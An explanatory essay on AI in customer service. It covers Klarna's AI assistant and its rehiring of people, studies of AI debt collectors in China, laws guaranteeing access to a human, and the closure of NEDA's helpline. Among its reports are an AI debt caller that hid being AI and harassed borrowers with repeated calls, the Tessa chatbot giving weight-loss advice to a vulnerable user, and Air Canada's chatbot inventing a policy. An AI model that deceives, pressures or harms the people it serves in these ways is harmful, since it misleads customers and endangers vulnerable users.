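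Employers may be tempted to use the software instead of letting workers hang up. If abuse sounds milder, managers can more easily expect workers to stay on the line, and the workers may hear more of it. The company also has less reason to fix the chatbot that annoyed the caller, because fewer of its staff will complain. Workers would be better protected if they could turn the software on and off and still end abusive calls.

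## Klarna's AI assistant and its renewed hiring of people

Klarna, a Swedish bank best known for letting shoppers pay later, has always had people answer some of its customers, despite its reputation for replacing its customer service workers with AI and then regretting it. Klarna announced in May 2025 that it was recruiting people again, but it also gave its AI more work that year. The change mainly concerned who would employ these workers and how good their service would be.

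### The first month

Klarna's AI assistant, which runs on OpenAI's models, is an AI agent, since it deals with customers itself and can manage refunds and returns. OpenAI's *Klarna* lists the results of the assistant's first month, early in 2024. It had 2.3 million conversations, two thirds of Klarna's customer service chats, and did "the equivalent work of 700 full-time agents". Customers were as satisfied with it as with people. They finished in under two minutes instead of 11, and repeat enquiries fell by 25 per cent. Klarna expected the system to add $40 million to its profit that year.

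All these figures come from Klarna, and OpenAI published them to promote its own products. Klarna also had reason to impress investors, since it had begun 2023 with steep losses and was reportedly hoping to sell shares to the public (Fortune, 2024).

In Sequoia Capital's 2024 interview *Klarna CEO Sebastian Siemiatkowski on Getting AI to Do the Work*, Siemiatkowski explained how the company built the system. The team began with disputes in which a customer says a parcel never came and the shop says it sent it. Workers had to collect evidence from both sides and decide who should pay, and they always had a backlog. The team built software to help them decide, and within months the workers had run out of cases and asked for more. Klarna let AI answer customers directly only after that.

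Siemiatkowski compared the AI to an employee who comes to work every day having forgotten everything about Klarna, so the company had to write instructions spelling out what experienced workers already knew. He admitted that the old manuals had been poor and said the new ones helped the human workers too. Some of the improvement in service may therefore have come from better manuals, which Klarna could have written without buying AI.

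He also said that workers had several chats open at once, so customers spent much of each chat (14 minutes on average by his account, not 11) waiting for a reply. The drop to two minutes saved customers time, but it doesn't mean that the AI did 11 minutes of a worker's labour in two.

### The work of 700 people

The figure of 700 is an estimate of how many full-time workers Klarna would have needed to handle the AI's chats. That is about 3,300 chats a month for each worker. If a chat lasts 11 minutes and a worker spends 130 hours a month on chats, she would need between four and five open at a time. That is a heavy load, so the estimate does not look inflated. However, Klarna would not have needed workers for every chat, because some customers may have asked the AI things they would never have waited to ask a person.

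The 700 worked for contractors, not for Klarna. Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that Klarna bought customer service from firms that employed hundreds of thousands of people. He said that, as far as he knew, nobody had lost a job, because these firms had plenty of other clients. He may have been right, but a contractor that loses work for 700 people will probably hire fewer people, and Klarna would have no reason to notice.

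Klarna's own staff also shrank, from 5,527 in 2022 to about 2,907 in 2025, because the company did not replace people who left, according to Entrepreneur's *Here's How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half*. These cuts were spread across the business and do not include the 700 contractor jobs.

In May 2025 Klarna still relied on "the few thousand human agents" of its contractors, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*, which cites a Bloomberg interview with Siemiatkowski. If there were 2,000 of these agents and the AI did the work of 700 more, the AI did about a quarter of the total work. As in the example of the 10,000 calls, AI can handle most contacts but a much smaller share of the work when people keep the longest ones, which at Klarna probably included phone calls and disputes.

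Klarna (2025) told investors in November that the AI was doing 853 full-time jobs and saving $60 million. The original estimate came to about $57,000 a job and the new one to about $70,000. If the two estimates are comparable, each of the 153 additional jobs would have to save about $131,000, far more than a customer service worker is likely to cost. Klarna may have changed its method, or the $60 million may be the total saved since the launch.

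### What the service cost

Klarna's accounts provide a better check than its estimates, although they combine customer service with other operations.

| Period | Customer service and operations |
|---|---|
| 2022 | $287 million |
| 2023 | $240 million |
| 2024 | $203 million |
| July to September 2024 | $44 million |
| July to September 2025 | $53 million |
| April to June 2025 | $51 million |
| April to June 2026 | $58 million |

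The annual figures come from Klarna's pre-IPO filing. Fintech Takes (2025) pointed out that costs fell by $47 million in the year before the AI's launch and by only $37 million in the launch year. The AI could still have saved $40 million if costs would otherwise have stopped falling, but Klarna had evidently been able to cut costs without it.

Costs have since risen, by 20 per cent year on year in one quarter (Klarna, 2025) and 14 per cent in another (Klarna, 2026). Better human support may explain part of the increase, but Klarna also had more customers to serve.

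Klarna prefers to quote its cost per transaction, which fell from $0.32 in early 2023 to $0.19 in early 2025, according to Customer Experience Dive (2025). A transaction must mean a purchase, because no company can pay a person to answer an enquiry for 19 cents. The figure can therefore fall because people buy more often without needing help, and the AI launched only about halfway through the period. Dividing the quarterly costs by Klarna's reported 3.4 million transactions a day in late 2025 and 3.8 million in mid-2026 gives about 17 cents both times, so the cost per purchase seems to have stopped falling.

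### What changed in May 2025

Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg in May 2025 that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" in organising customer service, and that the result was "lower quality". Many people, including Ivanova (2025) in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again*, took this to mean that AI had lowered the quality.

He may have been criticising the contractors at least as much as the AI. He then said Klarna would invest in "the quality of the human support", and described a plan to replace the outsourced workers, not the AI. *Klarna Grapples with AI-Led Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) describes the change as a move from outsourcing to hiring directly, and suggests that it could even save money.

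The plan began with two freelance workers, who could choose their own hours and work from anywhere in Sweden. Pay started at 400 kronor (about $41), presumably per hour. Siemiatkowski hoped to recruit some of Klarna's keenest customers. Outside customer service, Klarna still wasn't replacing employees who left, and a spokesperson told Ivanova that the company was "very much still AI-first".

Freelance work might suit people who deal with upset customers, because freelancers can log off after a bad chat, which few contact-centre workers can do. But they often have no sick pay and no colleague nearby to talk to. Fisher also doubts whether casual workers are right for the complex problems that AI leaves unresolved.

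Siemiatkowski had been inconsistent before about the need for human workers. In 2024 he told Sequoia Capital there was "no chance" that they would disappear soon, since some customers would always want one. In February 2025 he told Bloomberg that AI could already do every job that humans do. Reuters' *Europe's AI poster child Klarna taps the brakes on chatbots* (2025) reports that by September he was saying Klarna had "over indexed" on cutting costs and had spent six months correcting this. At the time, the company had just over two dozen vacancies of all kinds. Two months later it announced that the AI was doing 853 jobs, and Siemiatkowski told investors that Klarna would continue to invest in it.

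Klarna is still growing and does not appear to have given up on AI. In November 2026, it reported 122 million active customers for the third quarter, 7 per cent more than a year earlier (Klarna, 2026). On the same day, it announced a personal assistant for shopping and bookings, which only a small group of early users has (Klarna, *From returns to restaurant bookings*, 2026). This product is also called an AI assistant, but it is separate from the one that handles customer service.

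It is hard to tell whether the AI lowered the quality of service. Klarna reported that satisfaction stayed steady after the launch. But if the AI got the easy questions and people got the hard ones, the AI's ratings should have been higher, so equal ratings could mean that it did worse on comparable chats. Alibaba's trial compared similar chats, and customers rated the AI agent's chats 0.41 points lower out of 5. Gergely Orosz, a technology writer who tested Klarna's system in 2024, found it "underwhelming". It recited the company's documents accurately and soon passed him to a person. He described it as a filter, which fits the large amount of work that remained for people.

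### Customers who ask for a person at once

Siemiatkowski told Sequoia Capital that the AI did not handle about 30 per cent of conversations, most often because the customer's first message was "Agent". He thought bad experiences with other companies' chatbots had put most of these customers off, and that they would change their minds once they tried Klarna's.

Evgeny Kagan, Brett Hathaway and Maqbool Dada suggest another reason in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, a 2025 paper. In their online experiments, participants chose between queuing for a person who could certainly help and first trying a chatbot that might fail and pass them on. They used the chatbot less than they would have if they had only wanted to save time. Suppose a chatbot takes two minutes and solves 60 per cent of problems, while the wait for a person is six minutes. Starting with the chatbot takes 4.4 minutes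 on average, including the wait for customers who then have to queue. Many people will still choose the queue, because they dislike a first stage that may turn out to be useless. The researchers call this "gatekeeper aversion". A dislike of dealing with software can add to it, but they found the aversion even without that dislike.

More people used the chatbot when the researchers told them the average wait or explained more clearly what it could do. Klarna could try the same with customers who type "Agent". If Klarna instead hid the way to reach a person, the AI would handle more chats, but customers would have more reason to distrust it.

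Customers who are already angry may react badly if the chatbot seems human. In *Blame the Bot*, published in 2022, Cammy Crolic and colleagues analysed chats at an international telecoms company and ran four experiments. Giving a chatbot human features, such as a name and a face, made angry customers less satisfied, less favourable towards the company and less inclined to buy from it again. It had no such effect on other customers. The researchers' explanation is that people expect more of a human-like chatbot, and angry customers judge it especially harshly when it falls short. A company can reduce the problem by using a plainer chatbot for complaints, or by telling customers beforehand what the chatbot cannot do. The study used chatbots from before ChatGPT, and a system that met the higher expectations might not have this effect.

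Some people also dislike AI even when it performs well. In a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019, a chatbot phoned more than 6,000 customers of a financial company to sell them a loan. When customers did not know it was a chatbot, it sold as much as experienced workers did. When it said so at the start of the call, purchases fell by about 80 per cent. Klarna's rule was that customers should always know when they were talking to AI, but a bug in an early test hid this from a few thousand of them. Staff read the transcripts and thought the AI had done very well. Comparing those customers' ratings with the ratings of customers who knew would have been a useful way to study the effect of disclosure.

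Customers' dislike of AI service seems likely to fade as the systems improve. Nubank's customers were already nearly as satisfied with most of its AI agents as with its expert workers. Public opinion may change more slowly. In an Accenture survey cited by Fisher, only 18 per cent of more than 7,000 customers felt that technology had improved the service they received.

### What people contribute to difficult conversations

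A company that leaves difficult conversations to AI may lose the chance to repair a failure. Researchers have long debated a "service recovery paradox", in which customers end up more satisfied after a well-handled failure than if nothing had gone wrong. In 2007, Celso Augusto de Matos and colleagues pooled the studies and found this effect for satisfaction, but not for customers' intention to buy again. An AI agent can also offer a refund, and in simulated complaints GPT-5 was better at choosing remedies than at treating the customer well. But the people who took over from Alibaba's AI agent did badly with frustrated customers. Keeping people for these conversations helps only if they step in early enough and have some reason to make an effort.

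Workers can also bend a rule when applying it would be unreasonable. Suppose a customer disputes a payment because her parcel went to a neighbour who has since moved away. The courier's record shows a delivery, so under the rule the shop keeps the money. A worker might believe her and refund her anyway. Klarna could let its AI make small exceptions too, but it would have to trust the AI to recognise a good reason for one.

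AI can also make exceptions that nobody intended. Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount within 90 days. The airline had no such policy, but a Canadian tribunal held it responsible for the chatbot's answer. An AI that only repeats the company's documents, as Orosz found Klarna's did, avoids this mistake but cannot help the customer with the missing parcel.

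Discretion can also be unfair, because workers may be more generous to customers who plead or shout. An AI that applies the same rule to everyone would be fairer to people who don't argue. Klarna's launch figures do not include how many exceptions workers made or who received them, so they don't help in weighing discretion against a uniform rule.

AI could be better than human workers at helping companies understand why customers are angry, though companies may worry that automation will make them lose touch. Klarna told investors in November 2025 that each week it interviewed more than 200 customers and examined 5,000 interactions in detail. The interactions seem to include recordings of people using its products as well as service chats. The reviews produced about 75 proposed improvements a week, of which Klarna was making about 20. A company with complete chat records can search them for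 a fault that each worker has seen only once or twice.

The state of Klarna's old manuals also suggests that managers can miss problems when skilled workers work around them. Klarna's workers knew how to get round bad instructions, so nobody had to fix the instructions until the AI needed better ones. But workers can also report problems nobody thought to look for, and chat records don't include customers who gave up before explaining what was wrong. Klarna may hear from some of those customers in its interviews.

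The evidence on loyalty is the hardest to interpret. In a Gartner survey from December 2023, 64 per cent of customers said they would prefer companies not to use AI in customer service, and 53 per cent said they would consider moving to a competitor if they found out a company was going to do so. But people often threaten to leave companies and then stay. Klarna's customer numbers have grown since it launched the AI, but most new customers come across Klarna as a payment option at a shop's checkout and may never need help. It would be more useful to compare how many customers left after the AI handled their problem with how many left after a person handled a similar one.

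Siemiatkowski expects customers to become less loyal. He told investors that customers' own AI assistants would soon make it easy to switch banks, so banks could no longer get away with keeping callers on hold for 45 minutes. If he is right, bad service will cost companies more than it does now, whether it comes from AI or people.

### What customers gain from AI

Customers of a service staffed only by people often have to wait, especially at night or if they speak a less common language. Keeping one worker available for all 168 hours of the week takes at least five full-time employees, so covering each of the 35 languages Klarna's AI uses would take at least 175. Most would have little to do for much of the night, and customers would still have to wait whenever two wrote in the same language at once. No company would pay for this, so for many customers the realistic alternative to AI is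 to wait until morning or write in a second language.

These advantages matter in difficult conversations too. Someone who finds at two in the morning that a payment has emptied her account may be much less upset if she can stop it immediately than if a kind person calls her back at nine. Customers also differ in whether they value sympathy from a machine, and this difference matters more on a helpline than at a bank.

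The best arrangement for customers is probably an AI that answers at once and a person they can easily ask for. Klarna promises both. Other companies may not. Some governments have made access to a person a legal right.

### The legal right to reach a person

Spain's Law 10/2025 on customer service is one of the strictest laws of its kind. It took effect on 28 December 2025, and companies have until 28 December 2026 to comply. It covers suppliers of basic services such as water, energy and telephone lines, as well as other companies with at least 250 employees or annual turnover above €50 million. These companies may not rely only on answering machines or chatbots, and must let customers speak to a person on request. They must also answer 95 per cent of calls within three minutes on average and settle complaints within 15 working days.

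The three-minute rule could help workers as well as customers. In an earlier example, a centre received 300 six-minute calls an hour and needed at least 30 people. If calls arrive at random and nobody hangs up, it would need 35 people to answer 95 per cent of them within three minutes, according to the standard queueing formula. Each worker would then be free about a seventh of the time and have a chance to recover after a bad call. But a company could also meet the target by pressing workers to finish calls faster, or by making its AI so persistent that fewer customers ask for a person.

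The European Union has no general right of this kind, but several of its laws cover particular services. Under the Digital Services Act, online platforms must give users a way to contact them that does not rely only on automated tools. A 2023 directive on financial services sold at a distance lets customers ask for a person when a company uses tools such as chatbots to explain a contract. They have this right before they sign and, in justified cases, afterwards. Member states had to apply the directive from 19 June 2026.

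The EU's new consumer credit rules, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, matter more for Klarna because they extend to many pay-later loans. If a lender uses automated processing to judge whether a customer can repay, the customer can ask for a person to explain the decision, hear her side and review it. This right is stronger than being able to speak to someone, but it covers credit decisions, not problems such as a missing refund.

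A 2024 US aviation law requires airlines to let customers contact a live worker free of charge at any hour, by phone, chat or text. The Keep Call Centers in America Act, a bill two senators introduced in July 2025, would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a worker in the United States.

Most of these laws guarantee that customers can reach a person, but not that their problem will be solved. Under Spain's rules, the woman with the router could skip the chatbot and reach a worker within a few minutes, but he could still approve only £30 of her £45. Raising his limit would probably help both of them more, and companies can do that without a new law.

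## AI debt collectors in China

Debt collectors mostly call people who don't want to hear from them, whereas Klarna's customers contact the company because they want something. Field experiments with AI debt collectors have had almost opposite results. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations*, by Fang, Chang and colleagues, reports that AI collected 49 to 94 per cent more than workers when instructed to show a suitable emotion, but less than workers when the emotion was unsuitable. *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms*, by Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), reports that AI did much worse than people at a Chinese online lender. Borrowers whom the AI had called first had still repaid slightly less a year later.

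### Stern with some, gentle with others

Debt collectors have to vary their tone, whereas most contact-centre workers have to sound friendly whatever the customer does. Robert Sutton, who studied American bill collectors in 1991, found that their employer wanted them to convey urgency with a hint of irritation, but also to adjust to each debtor's behaviour. A collector may have to sound stern with someone she pities, or stay calm while someone abuses her. She also has to judge quickly whether a debtor who says he has no money has lost his job or is stalling again.

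Results are easier to measure in debt collection than in most emotional labour, because the lender's records show who paid and when. But repayments measure only the lender's success, so a borrower who pays with his rent money counts the same as one who had forgotten the due date.

### Showing the right emotion

Fang and colleagues ran two randomised experiments with a company that collects loans. The company did not tell borrowers that some of its callers were AI. The AI displayed the required emotions, both positive and negative, more accurately than the workers. This is unsurprising, since software can use the same tone on its hundredth call as on its first. A worker who has just taken abuse has to act friendly on the next call, and some of her irritation may show.

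Positive emotions suited borrowers who were slightly late, and negative emotions suited those who had repeatedly delayed payment. Someone who forgot a payment may need only a reminder and resent a threat, while someone who has put off several friendly callers may have learned that doing so has no consequences. The AI's advantage was larger when the suitable emotion was negative, perhaps because workers find it harder to sound stern all day.

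The gains are percentages of what workers collected. If workers collected 20 yuan of every 100 owed, the AI would have collected between 30 and 39. Leaving aside late fees, a gain of 94 per cent is possible only if workers collected no more than about half the money owed.

### When the instruction is wrong

When the AI was instructed to express unsuitable emotions, it got poor results, which Fang and colleagues blame on its "unwavering adherence" to the instructions. Human workers followed instructions less accurately, which protected the company when its instructions were wrong.

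Suppose, with invented figures, that the right tone collects 60 yuan of every 100 owed and the wrong tone collects 30. An AI that always follows the company's instructions collects 60 when the instruction is right and 30 when it is wrong. A worker who follows 70 per cent of all instructions, and otherwise uses the opposite tone, averages 51 when the instruction is right and 39 when it is wrong. The AI collects more on average if the instructions are right more than half the time.

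A worker with good judgement is harder for the AI to beat. If she follows 90 per cent of the right instructions but only half of the wrong ones, she collects an average of 57 when the instructions are right and 45 when they are wrong. The AI collects more than she does only if the instructions are right more than five times in six.

Workers may depart from a script because they can hear that the borrower is crying, or because they cannot keep up the required tone. Either kind of departure would help when the instruction is bad, but only the first is worth paying workers for. Managers can also learn from departures that an instruction is wrong, for example if workers who ignore it collect more. With an obedient AI, the company has to look for such mistakes deliberately, perhaps by trying a different tone on a few randomly chosen borrowers. Fang and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring.

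An AI that responded more freely to borrowers' feelings could have the opposite weakness, since borrowers would have a reason to feign desperation if that made the AI relent. Long, Liu and colleagues warn in *EmoDebt* that opponents can exploit AI agents negotiating over debts by faking negative emotions.

### The Chinese lender's calls

The lender in the study by Choi and colleagues makes unsecured loans, mostly to people under 30 and mostly at 24 per cent a year, the highest rate Chinese regulators allowed. It introduced AI callers in 2018. The AI checks the borrower's name, states the overdue amount and usually asks for payment within two hours. It sorts the answer into one of seven categories, such as a request for more time or a claim to have paid already, and replies accordingly. It also warns of late fees and damage to the borrower's credit record.

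The AI may mention calling the borrower's "emergency contacts", usually parents or colleagues whose names the borrower gave when registering. It uses the same scripts no matter how late the payment is. If a borrower yells, the AI can't match the response to any of its categories, so it ends the call.

The transcripts include examples of this rigidity. One woman said she would pay on the 15th, when she got her wages. The AI replied, "Having no money is not an excuse," and asked whether her family and friends could help. On another call, a man said the borrower was in detention for drunk driving and would not be out for about ten days. The AI told him how to pay through the app, whereas a worker could have made a note to call back later.

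The lender's human callers had templates but did not have to follow them closely, and part of their pay depended on how much they collected. For the experiment, the lender randomly divided 147,424 cases that began between April 2021 and November 2022, all involving borrowers who were late for the second time. In half the cases, the AI called from the second to the fifth day after the due date, and people called after that. In the other half, only people called.

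A second comparison used the lender's rule for small debts. The AI normally kept a case permanently if the borrower owed 300 yuan (about $42) or less in total principal, while people took over larger debts by the sixth day. Borrowers who owed 299 yuan should be much like those who owed 301, so a sudden difference in repayment at 300 yuan is probably due to the difference in callers. The table shows how much of the overdue payment the lender had collected, with later payments discounted slightly because the lender could have lent the money to someone else.

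| Days after the due date | AI first, then people | People only | Small debts, AI only | Debts just over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 18.0% | 26.8% | 16.8% | 20.6% |
| 5 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 41.8% | 46.8% |
| 10 | 61.2% | 63.5% | 58.1% | 65.8% |
| 30 | 73.4% | 74.1% | 73.3% | 82.4% |
| 360 | 80.2% | 80.9% | 82.8% | 87.5% |

In the randomised experiment, people made up most of the AI's shortfall within days of taking over, leaving a gap of 0.7 percentage points, or 7 yuan on a payment of 1,000. When the AI kept handling the case, the gap was still almost 5 points after a year. The early figures for small debts understate the AI's disadvantage, because it also made the first calls to about 80 per cent of borrowers whose debts were just over the limit.

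### Lasting damage

Borrowers who heard from the AI first also missed more of their later payments. They missed 62.7 per cent of the next month's payments, compared with 60.4 per cent for the other group, and a smaller gap remained a year later. Choi and colleagues conclude that contact with AI alienates people from the company.

The next month's result is good evidence that something about the first calls mattered. The later months are harder to interpret, because the lender kept borrowers in the same group whenever they were late again. Since most missed the next payment, the AI called many borrowers in its group repeatedly. They may have felt alienated, or learned that being late led only to a call they could easily put off.

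The researchers tested whether any weak start does lasting harm by looking at borrowers whose first calls came at weekends or from inexperienced workers. These borrowers also paid less at first, but the difference disappeared within days. Their initial shortfall was only 1 or 2 percentage points, though, compared with almost 9 for borrowers the AI called. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that an equally ineffective person might have done the same damage as the AI.

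The harm also did not vary consistently with credit score. Four days of AI calls did the most lasting damage among borrowers with the best scores. But *Better than Human* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft, examined borrowers with middling scores who had only one day of AI calls, and found the lasting damage among those with the lower scores.

### Promises to a machine

Both AI and human callers tried to get borrowers to promise to pay, because people dislike breaking promises. On the first call that borrowers answered, 44 per cent of those called by the AI promised to pay, compared with 65 per cent of those called by a person.

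| Borrowers who paid the same day | After a call from AI | After a call from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Had promised to pay | 34% | 54% |
| Had not promised | 22% | 28% |

A promise to pay was associated with a much larger rise in repayment when it was made to a human caller than when it was made to the AI. Human callers accepted promises to pay by the end of the next day, while the AI counted only promises to pay that day. People who promised a human caller therefore paid sooner even though they had more time.

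Choi and colleagues suggest that people feel they owe less to a machine and find it less unpleasant to break their word to one. They cite experiments in which people behaved less honestly towards computers. But borrowers may also have given the AI less serious answers to begin with. When it asked for payment within two hours, one replied "Okay, okay, okay, okay", which sounds more like a way to end the call than a commitment. A worker who asks when the borrower gets paid and agrees a time for payment has a better chance of getting the money.

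Workers also called back sooner after a borrower promised to pay, typically within about an hour and a half, compared with three and a half hours for the AI. The researchers estimate that differences in call timing explain only a small part of the gap in repayments. To test the moral explanation more cleanly, researchers could use the same convincing voice and script for every borrower and tell a random half that they were speaking to AI.

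### Why the two studies disagree

Neither company's AI seems to have introduced itself as AI. The Chinese lender's sample scripts contain no such announcement, and when one borrower asked whether he was talking to a robot, the AI repeated its demand for payment. But its synthetic voice was easy to recognise, so disclosure may matter less than whether borrowers can tell they are talking to an AI. If the AI that Fang and colleagues studied was more convincing, borrowers may have felt as much pressure to keep their word to it as to a person.

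Another difference is that the Chinese lender used the same scripts for everyone, while Fang and colleagues varied the emotion. But the lender's experiment covered only people who had paid late before, and its AI's stern words should have suited many of them. Perhaps stern words have little effect in a voice that is plainly artificial.

The Chinese lender's AI dates from 2021 and 2022, and current voice systems can hold a much more natural conversation. The most useful upgrade during the study raised collections over the first five days by 3 percentage points, far less than the 12-point gap. The upgrades mainly improved how well the AI recognised and understood speech, but it still answered from fixed scripts. The results are therefore little guide to what a system that could respond freely to a borrower's explanation would achieve. Better technology would not necessarily make people feel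 more obliged to a caller they knew was AI.

The workers may also have differed. The Chinese lender's callers could choose their own tone and had a financial reason to find one that worked. Workers told to show a particular emotion had less freedom, which could make them easier for AI to outperform.

The size of the advantage also depends on when researchers measure it. On the first day of calls, the Chinese lender's workers collected 49 per cent more than its AI, whereas Fang and colleagues report an advantage of at least 49 per cent for AI. After people took over the AI's cases, the workers' lead fell to about 4 per cent by the tenth day and less than 1 per cent after a year. A large early advantage can mean that borrowers paid sooner, with little effect on how many eventually paid.

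### Collectors who keep their jobs

Fang and colleagues recommend AI partly as a way to reduce burnout, because it would spare collectors from having to sound angry all day and from some of the anger they get in return. But the Chinese lender still employed more than 2,000 callers, and they handled the borrowers who had not paid after the first few days of AI calls. When the AI improved, workers who took over on the sixth day collected about 2 percentage points less that day, because more of the easy borrowers had already paid.

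The 2024 draft provides some evidence of how this affects workers. The lender assigned borrowers at random, so some workers got more of the difficult cases by chance. If a worker's share of borrowers with low credit scores was 2 percentage points above average for a month, she earned 477 yuan less, about a tenth of her pay. She was also 3.7 percentage points more likely to leave within three months.

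The lost pay seems to explain this better than Choi and colleagues' interpretation, which is that harder cases make the job more unpleasant. A typical worker had about 130 borrowers a day, so a rise of 2 percentage points added only two or three difficult ones. So few are unlikely to have exhausted her, but she might quit after losing a tenth of her wages. A company that gives AI the easy cases could avoid some of this harm by adjusting workers' targets for difficulty.

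### Calls that don't stop

Salaries give lenders a reason to give up on small debts. The AI draws no salary, and it kept calling non-payers almost twice a day for a year, while human callers eased off after the early weeks. Someone who never paid could have received about 600 calls over the last eleven months. The average overdue payment near the 300-yuan limit was about 143 yuan ($20). Based on the figures in the table, those months of calling brought in roughly 14 yuan ($2) for each original debt. No lender would pay a person to make these calls, so without the AI, many of these borrowers would have been left alone.

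Some borrowers may find a call from AI less humiliating. Help Net Security's *Consumers feel less judged by AI debt collectors* summarises *AI in Debt Collection* (2026), which studied European consumers. Older people were more sensitive to judgement from human callers and less sensitive to contact with AI. People in Spain and Poland more strongly preferred a human when trust and empathy were involved. Feeling less judged may also explain the broken promises, because borrowers then have less reason to pay just to avoid embarrassment.

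Lenders can also increase the pressure by contacting people the borrower knows. At the Chinese lender, the AI's disadvantage over the first few days was smaller after April 2022, when the company stopped all early calls to emergency contacts. Human callers had made these calls more often, so Choi and colleagues take this as a sign that the calls were effective. But *Angry Borrowers* (2021) found that at another Chinese lender, borrowers became 5.9 to 14.3 percentage points more likely to default after the lender contacted people they knew, apparently in retaliation. Such calls might bring in some money quickly and still make other borrowers refuse to pay. The comparison at the first lender is also weaker, because its AI changed over the same period.

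A gentler approach can have commercial benefits. In *基于应对理论的聊天机器人交互设计实证研究*, 叶, 王 and colleagues tested a chatbot designed around how people cope with debt. In a large field experiment, the chatbot got borrowers to pay sooner and made workers' later reminders more efficient, but it did not raise the final repayment rate.

### What the rules say about such calls

An American rule that took effect in November 2021 presumes harassment if a collector calls more than seven times in seven days about one debt. The Chinese lender's AI averaged 4.75 calls to each borrower on its first day and its workers averaged 6.12, so both would probably have exceeded that limit on the second day. The rule mainly covers outside agencies, not lenders collecting their own loans. American law also generally bars those agencies from telling a debtor's relatives or colleagues about the debt. In China, the regulator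 tightly restricts calls to emergency contacts, according to Choi and colleagues.

In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority requires lenders to show forbearance to customers in financial difficulty. Lenders must not press people to repay within an unreasonably short time or to borrow more to do so. A collector, whether AI or human, that demanded payment within two hours and told people to borrow from their families would probably break these rules.

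Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required that people be able to know when they are dealing with AI, unless it is obvious. A lender might argue that a plainly synthetic voice is obvious enough, but not a voice that sounds human. The Act also bans AI that exploits someone's economic situation to distort their behaviour in a way likely to cause significant harm. This ban would not cover an ordinary reminder, but it might cover an AI that used anger to push a poor borrower into a ruinous new loan.

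Since January 2023, China has required clear labels on synthetic speech and dialogue that could mislead the public. The rules concern internet services, so they may not cover a lender's phone calls. In the United States, the Federal Communications Commission decided in 2024 that AI voices count as artificial under the law on automated calls. Callers generally need consent to use them and must identify their business, but that law does not require them to disclose that the voice is AI.

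Telling people that the caller is AI could remove much of the advantage that Fang and colleagues found. Disclosure sharply reduced loan sales in the 2019 experiment by Xueming Luo, who also worked on Fang's study, and people may be even less willing to pay a machine. But concealment could eventually hurt human collectors too. Choi and colleagues expect that if people can no longer tell AI callers from human ones, they may assume every caller is AI and cooperate less with all of them.

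## An eating-disorders charity closes its helpline

Most borrowers in the Chinese experiments wanted the caller to go away, but people who contact a helpline often have nobody else to talk to. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, closed a helpline that nearly 70,000 people had used the year before. It had told volunteers that it would use more AI, including a chatbot called Tessa. Two days before the closure, it withdrew Tessa because the chatbot had given weight-loss advice to a woman with a history of eating disorders.

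### More calls, and more dangerous ones

The helpline opened in 1999 and took phone calls, online chats and texts. WHYY's *National Eating Disorders Association phases out human helpline, pivots to chatbot*, which carries an NPR investigation, reports that it had five or six paid staff, two supervisors and between 90 and 165 volunteers. Many of the volunteers had recovered from eating disorders themselves. Only the staff's work was emotional labour in Hochschild's sense, because the volunteers were unpaid. Staff trained the volunteers, monitored every emergency and took over the conversation if necessary.

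Abbie Harper, a staff member, writes in Labor Notes' *A Union Busting Chatbot?* (2023) that contacts rose by 107 per cent after the pandemic began. Those involving suicide, self-harm or child protection nearly tripled, so their share of the total grew. One volunteer, a 20-year-old student working from her college room, exchanged messages with a girl who said she was 11. The girl was suicidal, and her parents had told her they didn't believe in eating disorders.

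The helpline could not respond immediately to 46 per cent of first contacts, and people who left messages could wait six to 11 days for an answer. Staff told NPR that they felt overwhelmed and increasingly burned out, and more of them left. In *Chatbots Can't Care Like We Do*, Harper (2023) recalls that after an exhausting summer, managers asked staff to give up their last two summer Fridays off. Two staff members refused, which she calls their first collective action.

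### Two accounts of the closure

In 2022 the staff asked for more colleagues, ongoing training and opportunities for promotion, but not for higher pay. According to the National Labor Relations Board's case record, *National Eating Disorders Association* (2023), they then voted four to none to unionize, and the board certified the result on 27 March 2023. Four days later the charity told them their jobs would end.

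Harper calls this "union busting, plain and simple". NEDA denied any connection. Its managers told volunteers that the charity now counted as a "mandated reporter", with a legal duty to report dangers such as child abuse, and that this had changed its training and raised its insurance premiums. Lauren Smolar, a vice-president, said volunteers had no crisis training and that it was unacceptable for people to wait a week or more for information. She thought people in crisis should contact 988, the national suicide and crisis line.

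The timing makes the workers' suspicion reasonable, but the helpline had real problems before the vote. The union filed a charge of unlawful dismissal, and one person filed a separate charge. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB) approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May, according to its *NEDA* (2023) and a second NLRB record, so it never ruled on the charity's motives.

The workers and the charity largely agreed that too few people, with too little training, were dealing with too many dangerous situations. The workers wanted more staff and training, while the charity decided to close the service. Choosing between these responses would require knowing what a properly staffed helpline would have cost, and neither account includes a figure.

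They also disagreed about whether Tessa was a replacement. On 7 June NEDA's chief executive, Liz Thompson, said that people had confused two separate decisions, and that the charity had not meant to suggest Tessa could offer the same human connection. But in a recorded call on 31 March, the board's chair had told staff that the helpline would wind down "with a transition to Tessa". NEDA probably never expected the chatbot to hold the same conversations as the volunteers, but it did plan to offer Tessa once they had gone, so it is understandable that the staff called this a replacement.

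CWA, the union that NEDA's staff joined, reports that workers at another American helpline, the National Abortion Hotline, have since won a three-year contract that limits their employer's power to introduce AI unilaterally. The hotline workers had held a one-day strike over the issue.

### What Tessa was designed to do

Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, a psychologist at Washington University in St. Louis, helped lead the team that created the chatbot Tessa with money from NEDA. Tessa took users through eight conversations on topics such as body image, exercise and critical comments. It could send only replies that people had written in advance. *The Challenges in Designing a Prevention Chatbot for Eating Disorders* (Chan, Fitzsimmons-Craft and colleagues, 2022) describes it as a prevention programme for women aged 18 to 30 who were at risk of an eating disorder.

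Tessa's designers excluded women from their trial if they already seemed to have an eating disorder, and told them how to reach NEDA's helpline. They therefore relied on the helpline for the people the chatbot was not meant to treat. NEDA removed that safeguard when it closed the helpline and promoted Tessa on its website.

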